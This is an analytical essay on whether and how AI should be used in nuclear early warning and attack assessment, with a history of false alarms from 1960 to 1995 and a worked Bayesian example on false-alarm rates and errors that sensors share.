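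An enemy might also deceive the software. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, describes an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector to change the light falling on a stop sign. People could hardly see the change, but an AI system classified the sign as a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit. Someone who understood a warning classifier well might make a harmless object look like a missile, or hide a real one. Deceiving an infrared satellite would be much harder, but an enemy planning a nuclear attack would have a strong reason to try. Tamburrini calls for a thorough assessment of AI in early warning and does not propose a ban.

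Dumbacher's proposal is less absolute than "off-limits" suggests. She writes that confirming a launch from satellite or radar data should remain "only partially automated", and that AI tools should not replace the operators who report incoming missiles. She allows AI to compare photographs of bombers at an airfield from one day to the next, though such work can contribute to strategic warning. The exclusion also seems temporary, since she wants people to keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI's inherent problems. A program that labelled doubtful tracks for an operator would break a complete ban but might fit her standard of partial automation.

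The shortage of data is a stronger reason to keep AI out of the later stages of attack assessment than out of detection. Infrared satellites detect much the same signal from a missile launched in a test as from one launched in an attack, so developers can train a detector or a track classifier on records of tests and regional wars. But those records could not train a program to judge whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war.

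Hallucination, in the usual sense of a fluent false statement, is mainly a problem of language models, which suggests a narrower rule that would exclude them and allow trained classifiers. In his speech, Kimball quotes an article by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan considers language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque to be trusted with mission-critical tasks" such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. The narrower rule would also require fewer changes to existing systems, since there is no public evidence that any country uses a language model in its nuclear warning chain.

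Supporters of the narrow promise reply that keeping AI out of early warning could preserve errthat AI would remove. The National Security Commission on AI, for which McGuire worked, wanted AI to help "validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections", as Tamburrini quotes it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it can give leaders longer to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that better detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if the military manages hazards such as automation bias and hallucination. These arguments give a reason to accept AI's risks only if it makes warnings more accurate or gives leaders more time.

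It may also be too late for a complete ban. Kimball quotes Admiral Correll's statement to Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret large streams of data. Correll did not say that this included attack assessment, but a ban would require STRATCOM to find out where its analysts already depend on the technology.

Even a strict ban might not keep out AI output from other systems. Shanahan's article for the Arms Control Association notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that the armed services have a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors that feed the nuclear enterprise or could do so. An AI-written intelligence summary from one of these could reach an officer whose own equipment contained no AI. Dumbacher's partial answer is to track where information comes from. The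 National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already adds a notice to reports with machine-generated content. Such labels could help officials on a threat conference call follow her advice to consider only verified and unaltered data, provided that anyone who summarized the reports kept the labels.

### Changing the launch posture

Others think the main danger is how little time leaders have to decide. Under launch on warning, leaders must act before they can find out whether the warning was true, so an analytical error could cause a nuclear war. In a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

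The proposal to give up launch on warning is much older than the current interest in AI. In *How to Avert a Nuclear War*, a 2015 New York Times opinion article, James Cartwright, a former STRATCOM commander, and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, urged the American and Russian presidents to give it up together. Bruce Blair campaigned for the same change for much of his later career.

In Blair's timetable, a president who waited until the 35th minute would know whether the attack was real, whatever the computers had reported, because the first warheads of a real attack would already have exploded. Waiting protects against a bad classifier, an old rule-based program, a hacker or a tired officer, without requiring a definition of AI. It also makes the argument about human control less pressing, because leaders would no longer have to choose between trusting an assessment and losing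 the chance to retaliate.

A government could also lengthen the decision without giving up launch on warning entirely. Dumbacher suggests requiring a period for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a nuclear decision, and requiring presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike. She thinks accuracy should come before speed because the United States could still retaliate after an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a milder recommendation, that AI tools support the decision process "but not necessarily speed it up".

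Better software can do little when time is very short, as the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Software might classify the missile in that time, but no sensor could have shown what was inside it. Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a reason to add AI to respond faster. Someone who sees the time pressure as the problem would instead conclude that Pakistan needs forces and procedures that do not require an answer in 45 seconds.

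The main objection is that launch on warning helps deter an attack. An enemy cannot expect to destroy a country's missiles on the ground if they would be launched before its attack arrived. A state that gave up the option might lose many of its land-based missiles, along with leaders and communication links it needed to retaliate, so an enemy might be more tempted to strike first in a severe crisis. Defenders of the option therefore think that ending it to reduce the risk of an accidental attack could make a deliberate one more likely.

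AI may strengthen this objection. Su and colleagues explain that better sensors and target recognition could help a country find its rival's mobile missiles and submarines. The rival might then adopt launch on warning, so that its weapons would be in the air before anyone could destroy them. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing describe Chinese and Russian concern that American technology will eventually track mobile launchers. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, said that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding on to launch-on-warning postures more firmly, despite long debate among experts.

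The strength of the objection depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. It is weak for Britain, which keeps its entire arsenal on submarines, and fairly weak for the United States as long as American submarines stay hidden. It is stronger for a state with a small arsenal or few secure submarines. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and advanced sensors could make even American submarines easier to find. It proposed adding road-mobile missiles. These would also help protect the ability to retaliate without having to launch within minutes, although better tracking could threaten them too.

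Supporters of the narrow promise can also object that a change of posture is a much bigger demand. American officials spent a couple of years negotiating one sentence with China about human control, and it did not require either country to change its forces. A rival also could not easily verify a promise to wait, because a missile that crews can fire within minutes can still be fired on warning. States could make the promise more credible with physical changes, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, but this would increase the worry about a surprise attack.

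The quality of the analysis would still matter if a state gave up launch on warning. After a single unexplained nuclear explosion, leaders would need to know who had fired the missile, and software would help trace it. Giving up launch on warning would also do little to stop a false strategic warning from prompting a first strike.

### Where the views conflict

The table shows how each view would apply to the same proposals.

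| Proposal | Extend control to the analysis | Keep AI out of assessment | Change the launch posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags doubtful tracks for an operator | Accept if the operator can check and overrule it | Reject, or allow as partial automation | Accept; its errors matter less |
| A language model drafts the attack assessment | Accept only if officers can test what it says | Reject | Secondary |
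| Keep launch on warning but improve the software | Accept if people still have time to check | Accept if the improvement does not use AI | Reject |

People who would extend human control to warning and assessment and people who would exclude AI from them disagree mainly about whether officers can check its output during an attack. A ban would give up a useful tool for little gain if officers can do this, but if they cannot, requiring them to supervise the software would only give the appearance of control. A state could avoid part of this dispute by allowing AI only where operators can compare its output with the original data. That comparison is easier for an object's track than for a judgement about an enemy's purpose.

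Extending control also conflicts with launch on warning. Amoroso and colleagues want software designed to slow people down at the most serious decisions. A two-minute check would use more than a quarter of the president's seven minutes in Blair's timetable, and it would not fit if the missile's flight lasted only 15 minutes. A government that wanted this kind of control would need more time, and the surest way to get it is to change its launch posture.

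Keeping AI out of assessment would not remove errors in conventional software, such as the false attack warning that NORAD's computers produced in 1979. A change of posture would protect against errors in both AI and conventional software, so its supporters can treat the choice of software as secondary. But they have sought this change for decades without success, and rules about AI could still reduce the risk in the meantime.

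Kimball combines several of these proposals. He would let AI assist with early warning only if it remains physically disconnected from launch authority, and he would keep it out of choosing nuclear targets. Physical separation would prevent software from launching a weapon by itself, but a false assessment could still persuade a president to give the order, so Kimball's proposal also depends on giving leaders more time.

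## Whether people caught past false alarms, and how

In every known case, people recognized a false warning of nuclear attack before anyone fired a nuclear weapon. Supporters of the launch-decision norm can cite this as evidence that officers and leaders will reject a wrong assessment. People who think the norm is not enough can reply that the officers had information and time that another warning system might not have given them. Which view the cases support depends on how people found each error. American records from 1978 to 1980 are unusually detailed on this point, while accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely largely on what participants said years later.

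| Date | What the system reported | Where the error arose | What made people doubt it | Time to settle | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Dozens of missiles | A radar picked up echoes from the moon | Accounts vary | Unclear | NORAD's highest alert, by one account |
| June 1978 | A possible attack | Computer at one radar | Sensors that should have reported first had not | 7 minutes | Threat assessment conference |
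| 3 October 1979 | One missile off Oregon | One radar | No second radar saw it | Minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Simulated data in NORAD's computers | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Under 6 or 8 minutes | Fighters and the president's command plane took off |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Equipment that sent out NORAD's messages | Sensors showed nothing and screens disagreed | 32 minutes | Bomber crews started their engines |
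| September 1983 | Five missiles | Satellites, apparently deceived by sunlight | Too few missiles, and no confirmation | Minutes for the first judgement | Senior Soviet warning officers |
| January 1995 | A possible submarine missile | Notice of a research launch went astray | The track led away from Russia | Minutes | President Yeltsin |

### How many alarms there were

After two false alerts in one week in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the conference calls officers had held over 18 months. The highest level of call, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

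| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January–June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |

The first column adds up to 3,703 routine conferences, which officers held when a sensor picked up something that needed explaining or when a change to a sensor might produce odd data, so the total is not a count of false alarms. The 147 conferences on possible threats to North America are a better measure. They took place about once every four days, and officers took only four events to the next level.

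One of the four was the Soviet training launch from the Kurile Islands, which involved real missiles. In another, a radar misidentified what it detected. The other two began in NORAD's computer and communications equipment. NORAD told the senators that such equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such errors before June 1980.

Even the number of serious alarms is uncertain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. A White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), supports the senators' lower count. It reports that officers had kept the incident below the level of a threat assessment conference.

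### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The data came from attack-simulation software that NORAD was using to test its new computer system. The simulated data somehow reached the live warning display, and the computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

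Many retellings blame one person for loading the wrong tape. UPI (2019), for example, reported that a lieutenant colonel had accidentally fed a war-games tape into the warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified papers on these alerts, calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. In a letter the National Security Archive has published, written the March after the false alarm, NORAD's commander said that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

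The best account of how officers caught the error is a secret report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. It is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a memorandum by William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. But some sensors also sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers at both places had noticed details that did not fit a real attack.

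NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites and the radars were working. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the radar sites also confirmed to the warning centre that they saw no attack. By Brown's account, officers in a threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD reached its own assessment after eight minutes.

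NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. That sounds more confident than Brown's account of their first reaction. They were explaining why nobody had told the president, so they had a reason to stress how early they had doubted the warning.

By then, ten fighters had already taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Accounts disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown had reason to reassure the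 president, but his account was secret and written within two weeks of the event. Later writers may have confused this alarm with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

The most famous story about that day may involve a similar confusion. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski and later headed the CIA, recounted what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November, but the hour and the rising count also resemble the false alert of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. On either night, the alarm reached an adviser ready to recommend retaliation, even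 though officers at the command posts had within minutes found reasons to doubt it.

Brown concluded that the system placed "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". This is a fair description, but the officers could override NORAD's computers only because some sensor data reached them by another route. NORAD had seen the risk of testing software on the live system and had asked for a separate computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. GAO reported that after the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test facility for $16 million.

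### The alerts of 1980

The alerts of May and June 1980 came from a different part of the system, the equipment that put NORAD's analysis into messages for other command posts. The analysis itself was correct throughout. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. A faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

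Brown gave Carter a timed account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while 9,000 appeared at the Pentagon's alternate command centre. The numbers vanished before anyone acted. On 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and then quickly 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch because its screens received data by another path. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

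Strategic Air Command's display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first false report. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterward 220 more that had supposedly already landed. Officers there would almost certainly have noticed if 220 nuclear missiles had landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post judged the data false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Yet it took 32 minutes to end the threat assessment conference. The Pentagon's duty officer had convened it to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But convening it also started a standard precaution, preparing the Pacific commander's airborne command post for flight. The aircraft took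 off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours.

On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. After the first alert, NORAD had installed a program to recognize the error, but it did not prevent the second alert. This time officers determined faster that the alarm was false, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

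The press blamed a 46-cent chip, which probably did fail, though NORAD could not reproduce the failure in later tests. GAO also blamed inadequate software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts, and the test messages were designed to look like attack warnings.

These alerts left Brown more worried than he had been in November. He told Carter that they had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater shared his concern. They found "an air of confusion" after officers had recognized the error, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with false data.

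### When officers departed from procedure

Officers caught two less famous alarms without directly seeing data that contradicted them. On 21 June 1978, a computer error at a radar caused a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the third that year. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) explains that this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence. Sensors that should have detected a real attack earlier had reported nothing, so an attack seemed very unlikely from the start.

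The alarm of 3 October 1979 was harder to dismiss. At four in the morning, the Pentagon connected Odom to a conference call about a missile that one of three west-coast radars had reported. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) describes how NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system", while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The procedure called for the duty officer to add Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the call. The officer considered doing so but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

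An automated system that followed the written procedure would have woken the defense secretary. The officer's restraint looks wise because the missile did not exist. If it had been real, he would have kept senior leaders out of the discussion for the few minutes available.

A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a "high confidence" track of a real object, which turned out to be falling from orbit. High confidence that a sensor is working or has found something is different from high confidence that an attack is under way, and a tired person on a conference call could easily confuse the two.

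Investigators did not quickly find the cause of the October alarm. Two days later, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look less likely as the cause. He added that the radar's software was supposed to distinguish falling objects from missiles. The senators and GAO later attributed the alarm to a rocket body close to falling out of orbit. If they were right, the software had failed at a task it was designed to do.

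### 26 September 1983

Most of what the public knows about the 1983 Soviet alarm comes from interviews and memoirs published after the Cold War. No official record as detailed as Brown's reports seems to be available. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellite control centre south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. It rated the report as highly reliable.

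Petrov had to tell his superiors whether he believed the warning, and he reported a false alarm without yet knowing whether he was right. He thought five missiles were too few for an attack, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only recently. Operators watching the satellites' images could not see a rocket plume. Ground radars also detected nothing, but in the first minutes this was weak evidence, because missiles from the United States would still have been below the radars' horizon.

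The system failed at the first step, detection. The Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a missile's plume would stand out against dark space. A few days after the autumn equinox, sunlight apparently reflected off high clouds into the sensors at that angle. If one patch of sunlit cloud produced all five reports, the last four added no evidence to the first, although on a screen they would have looked like a growing attack.

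Petrov controlled no weapons and could neither order a launch nor forbid one, though popular accounts often say that he alone decided whether there would be a nuclear war. His superiors could have disregarded his opinion or waited for radar data. On one reading of the record, Soviet planners had chosen to absorb a strike before retaliating, in which case even a confirmed warning might not have led to a launch.

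His judgement still mattered, because without it the alarm would have gone up the chain with the duty officer's support at a tense time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two of President Reagan's speeches that year had raised the fears of the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, "to a fever pitch". Andropov had ordered a greater effort on RYaN, an intelligence programme that looked for signs of a Western surprise attack. A false report of missiles would have seemed to confirm that such an attack was under way.

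Petrov's case is therefore the best evidence that a person can reject an alarm in a tense period with little evidence against it, but its outcome also depended the most on who was on duty. Petrov was an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought another officer might have passed the alarm on as real. Nobody can test that, and Petrov was not an impartial judge of his colleagues.

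### The moon in 1960 and a research rocket in 1995

In two other cases the sensors had detected something real. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, while one from a missile 3,000 miles away takes about three-hundredths of a second. Software that assumed an echo came from one of the most recent pulses would have placed the moon far too close. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying that NORAD received a report of dozens of missiles and went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive gives a less dramatic account, in which people quickly understood that the report was false. By one often-repeated account, an officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York.

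On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it, and its first minutes of flight resembled those of an American missile launched from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

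Analysts dispute how seriously Russian commanders took the warning. The radar had correctly detected a large rocket in flight, so a better detector would not have helped. Officers lacked the letter announcing the launch, which software might have found by searching official messages for planned launches. This is one argument for using AI to bring such information to officers. Of these cases, this warning went highest up the chain of command, perhaps because no one could dismiss the rocket as an equipment fault.

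### Why the checks worked

In nearly all the American cases, officers could consult data that had not passed through the part that failed. In 1979 and 1980, this depended as much on how the data were routed as on the officers' judgement. Hart and Goldwater explain that the infrared satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. Data from every other sensor, including the northern radars that watched for land-based missiles, went only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. The command posts could therefore check warnings of some kinds of attack independently much better than others.

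Officers also needed a reason to distrust what they saw. In June 1980 the errors were absurd enough to make them suspicious. The simulated attack of November 1979 was much more convincing because it was designed to look real, and NORAD's staff at first treated it as real. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes, however, that US-Soviet relations were fairly calm at the time, so there was some doubt from the beginning.

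In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan is more pessimistic. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. A real test would have given officers real launches to match with the false ones. Sagan treats the alerts as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a system with so many closely connected parts. He also argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

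People had little time to catch the false alarms, but they had enough. By Brown's account, the November alarm took at most six minutes to settle, which falls within the period in Blair's timetable when officers first notify the president. The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 32 minutes, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia, although officers had privately reached their conclusion much sooner. In October 1979, part of the evidence that the alarm was false was that the predicted impact time was passing, and a government that intends to launch on warning cannot wait for that.

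People still disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alerts had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war, because the human part of the system had worked. A commentary in Warrior Maven cites their finding that no missile attack conference had ever taken place and calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, since no president was about to order a launch, but crews started bomber engines and a command aircraft took off in response to false warnings.

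Precautions such as preparing bombers could also alarm the Soviets, even if American officers corrected the error on their own screens. Five days after the November alert, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials sent a sharp reply, and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might raise their own, possibly starting a chain reaction. One official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

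### What the record leaves out

If people had failed to catch a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to write about it, so a record of survived cases cannot show how often the checks would fail. The known cases are also few, with ten serious alarms in total: three threat assessment conferences by June 1978, four in 1979 and 1980, and the alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995. If the checks had a one-in-ten chance of failing each time, independently, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance of their working in all ten cases, so this record does not justify much confidence in them.

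The evidence has some value, because partial failures would also have left traces. Hart and Goldwater could have found false alarms that reached a missile attack conference, but they found none. People stopped the American alarms well before a launch order, which suggests that the system had more than one check left. But officials have not published all the cases, and the public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alert for decades. Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without causing alerts, and there is no comparable public count of them.

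Nearly everything known about past false alarms concerns the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. China, India and Pakistan have published no similar records, and a Pakistani officer would have far less time than Odom had. The record contains no missed attack, since nobody has launched a nuclear missile at a country with a warning system. It therefore shows that people could reject false warnings, but it can't show whether they would have accepted a true one, because officers who dismissed every warning would have had the same perfect record. The experiments on automation bias, discussed below, test the opposite tendency.

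### Which checks would survive a single AI system

If one AI system combined all the satellite and radar data and wrote the assessment that every command post read, it could make some of the old checks faster. In November 1979, officers needed about a minute to notice that the satellites showed none of the missiles on the display. A program without machine learning could have compared the display with the satellite data almost at once. After the 1980 alerts, NORAD added programs that traced each outgoing message to check that it matched the original data.

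Where an error arises matters more than how capable the software is. In June 1980, NORAD's computers analyzed the sensor data correctly, but a circuit corrupted the results as they were sent out. Even if an AI system had replaced those computers and judged the data perfectly, SAC would still have received a false warning. Officers found the error by comparing the warning with sensor data, which they could do only because SAC had its own connection to the sensors.

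The November alarm began when data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's system. Developers would have to train a machine-learning model for attack assessment partly on simulated attacks. A model trained on similar simulations might classify the November data as a real attack with high confidence, because the data would match its training examples better than any real attack could. To catch the error, the model would need information about the data's source as well as their content.

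Odd-looking output would also become a less useful clue. An officer who sees a count jump from 2 to 200, or a report of missiles that have landed without an explosion, can tell that something is broken. Fusion software that smooths out inconsistencies, or a language model that writes them up as a clear paragraph, might remove these signs. Differences between command posts would disappear too if they all read the same assessment. This happened in 1980, when NORAD made a temporary repair by switching to a backup computer that gave every command post the same information. The switch prevented conflicting displays, but it also meant that officers could no longer discover a fault by comparing them.

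An officer could still reason from the number of missiles, as Petrov did, if the system's assessment gave that number. He could also still use his knowledge of the political situation, but this would be a less independent check if the system had already used the same intelligence to judge how likely an attack was. He might then count the intelligence twice, once through the system's estimate and once through his own judgment. He could decline to raise an alarm, as the duty officer did in October, only if the software left the decision to escalate to a person.

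After the June alerts, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on "ambiguous computer information", according to Time. That assurance depends on people being able to see that the information is ambiguous. In 1980 they could, because the sensors and the computers visibly disagreed. SAC then changed its instructions. Its duty officer previously had to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, he would first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, which an officer with a single fused display could not do.

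## Whether machine learning would make false alarms rarer

Officers caught past false alarms mainly by comparing them with other data. If machine learning made false alarms much rarer, those comparisons would matter less. How much a better sensor helps depends on how rare attacks are and whether different sensors tend to make the same mistakes.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that an attack is under way on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

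chance of attack, given an alarm = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (how likely an attack was before the warning came), d is the share of attacks the sensor detects, and f is its false-alarm rate. With these figures, b × d is 0.0000099 and (1 − b) × f is about 0.001. Dividing the first by their sum gives the probability that a warning reflects a real attack, which is 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

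The table shows the same calculation for 100 million days. An attack occurs on 1,000 of those days in normal times and on 100,000 of them in a long crisis with a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, both giving the alarm | 980 | 100 | 91% |
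| Two sensors, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 980 | 50,000 | 2% |
| One sensor in a crisis | 99,000 | 99,900 | 50% |

The sensor is rarely wrong on any given day, but there are so many days without an attack that false alarms greatly outnumber true ones. Someone who knows that the sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks might still assume that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial signals, warns against this mistake using an example with the same base rate.

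If machine learning cut f from 0.001 to 0.0001 and changed nothing else, the chance that an alarm is real would rise to 9 per cent, and ten alarms in eleven would still be false. Even that improvement may be hard to achieve. Computer security has a similar problem, because attacks are rare among many harmless events. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field gave false alarms on about 1 in 100 harmless events, and very few reached 1 in 1,000.

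Adding a second sensor as good as the first helps much more. If their errors are independent, both detect an attack 0.99 × 0.99 = 98 per cent of the time, and both give a false alarm on only 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 day in a million. A double alarm is then 91 per cent likely to be real. But if the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both give a false alarm on 0.001 × 0.5 = 1 day in 2,000, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to 2 per cent.

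In the crisis, b rises to 0.001, and a single alarm from the original sensor is as likely to be real as false, although the sensor has not changed. When both sensors in a pair raise an alarm, the same two-sensor calculation gives a 99.9 per cent probability that it is real if the sensors are independent, and 66 per cent if they share half their false alarms.

Nobody knows the real base rate, and officers receive much more than a daily yes or no. But the false-alarm rate in the example is not unrealistically high. NORAD held four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, about one every 137 days, and none concerned a real attack.

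### Errors that two sensors share

Dual phenomenology works because infrared sensors and radars usually fail for different reasons. In the example, an independent second sensor would repeat only 1 in 1,000 of the first one's false alarms by chance. If shared errors raised that to 1 in 100, an alarm from both would be about 50 per cent likely to be real instead of 91 per cent.

Machine learning could introduce shared errors in several ways. Most obviously, a single model could process both streams of data, so that one flaw affects both. Two separate models could also learn from the same simulated missiles and share the simulation's errors.

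The labels on the training data are a less obvious way that radar and infrared systems could come to share errors. To train a radar classifier, engineers need to know which past tracks were real missiles, and the quickest way to find out may be to look up what the infrared system reported at the time. The radar model would then learn to reproduce the infrared system's judgments, including its mistakes.

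Testing one sensor at a time would reveal none of this. Suppose that machine learning cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, but half of those that remain now occur in both sensors at once. Both sensors would then give a false alarm together on 1 day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years, compared with about once in 2,700 years for the old independent pair. A double alarm from the improved sensors would be only 16 per cent likely to be real.

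A shared point of failure is a risk of careless design and is not unique to machine learning. NORAD's conventional computers were also one. Engineers can reduce the risk by training two models on separate data with separate labels, but they have to do so deliberately, because reusing data and code is cheaper.

### Training on tests instead of attacks

A model can learn to recognize a single rocket from records of test launches and regional wars. Hruby and Miller note that for newer or less tested missiles, developers may have to add simulated data based on physical models of rocket combustion.

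But the records contain no large nuclear attack. In such an attack, hundreds of missiles might leave their silos within minutes, their plumes might overlap in the image, and the attacker might jam radars or damage satellites. A model could identify the first missile correctly and still miscount the rest, and officers use the count to infer the attacker's purpose.

A classifier has to sort whatever it receives into the categories it learned. If it was trained only on missiles, satellites, debris and clutter, it will divide its confidence among those four even when the object is something else, and it may assign nearly all of that confidence to one category. Hruby and Miller call this "brittle failure", but they think machine learning, given enough data, typically covers many more conditions than written rules do.

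A good test score does not rule out such a failure. Amoroso and colleagues point out that accuracy is a statistical measure of many outputs and does not let anyone predict a particular one. A launch detector that proved highly accurate in testing could still, on one occasion, report missiles that do not exist.

Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would "almost certainly" have interpreted the simulated attack of November 1979 as real. This mistake is likely if the AI received only the exercise data, but an AI connected directly to the satellites and radars might have detected that their data conflicted with the exercise.

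### Results on unfamiliar images

Public research on detecting small, faint objects in infrared images gives some idea of how much performance falls when conditions change. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 neural networks under identical conditions, then tested each on images from the dataset it had learned from and from two others. They measured the share of targets each network found and its false-alarm pixels, meaning those in objects it reported where there was no target.

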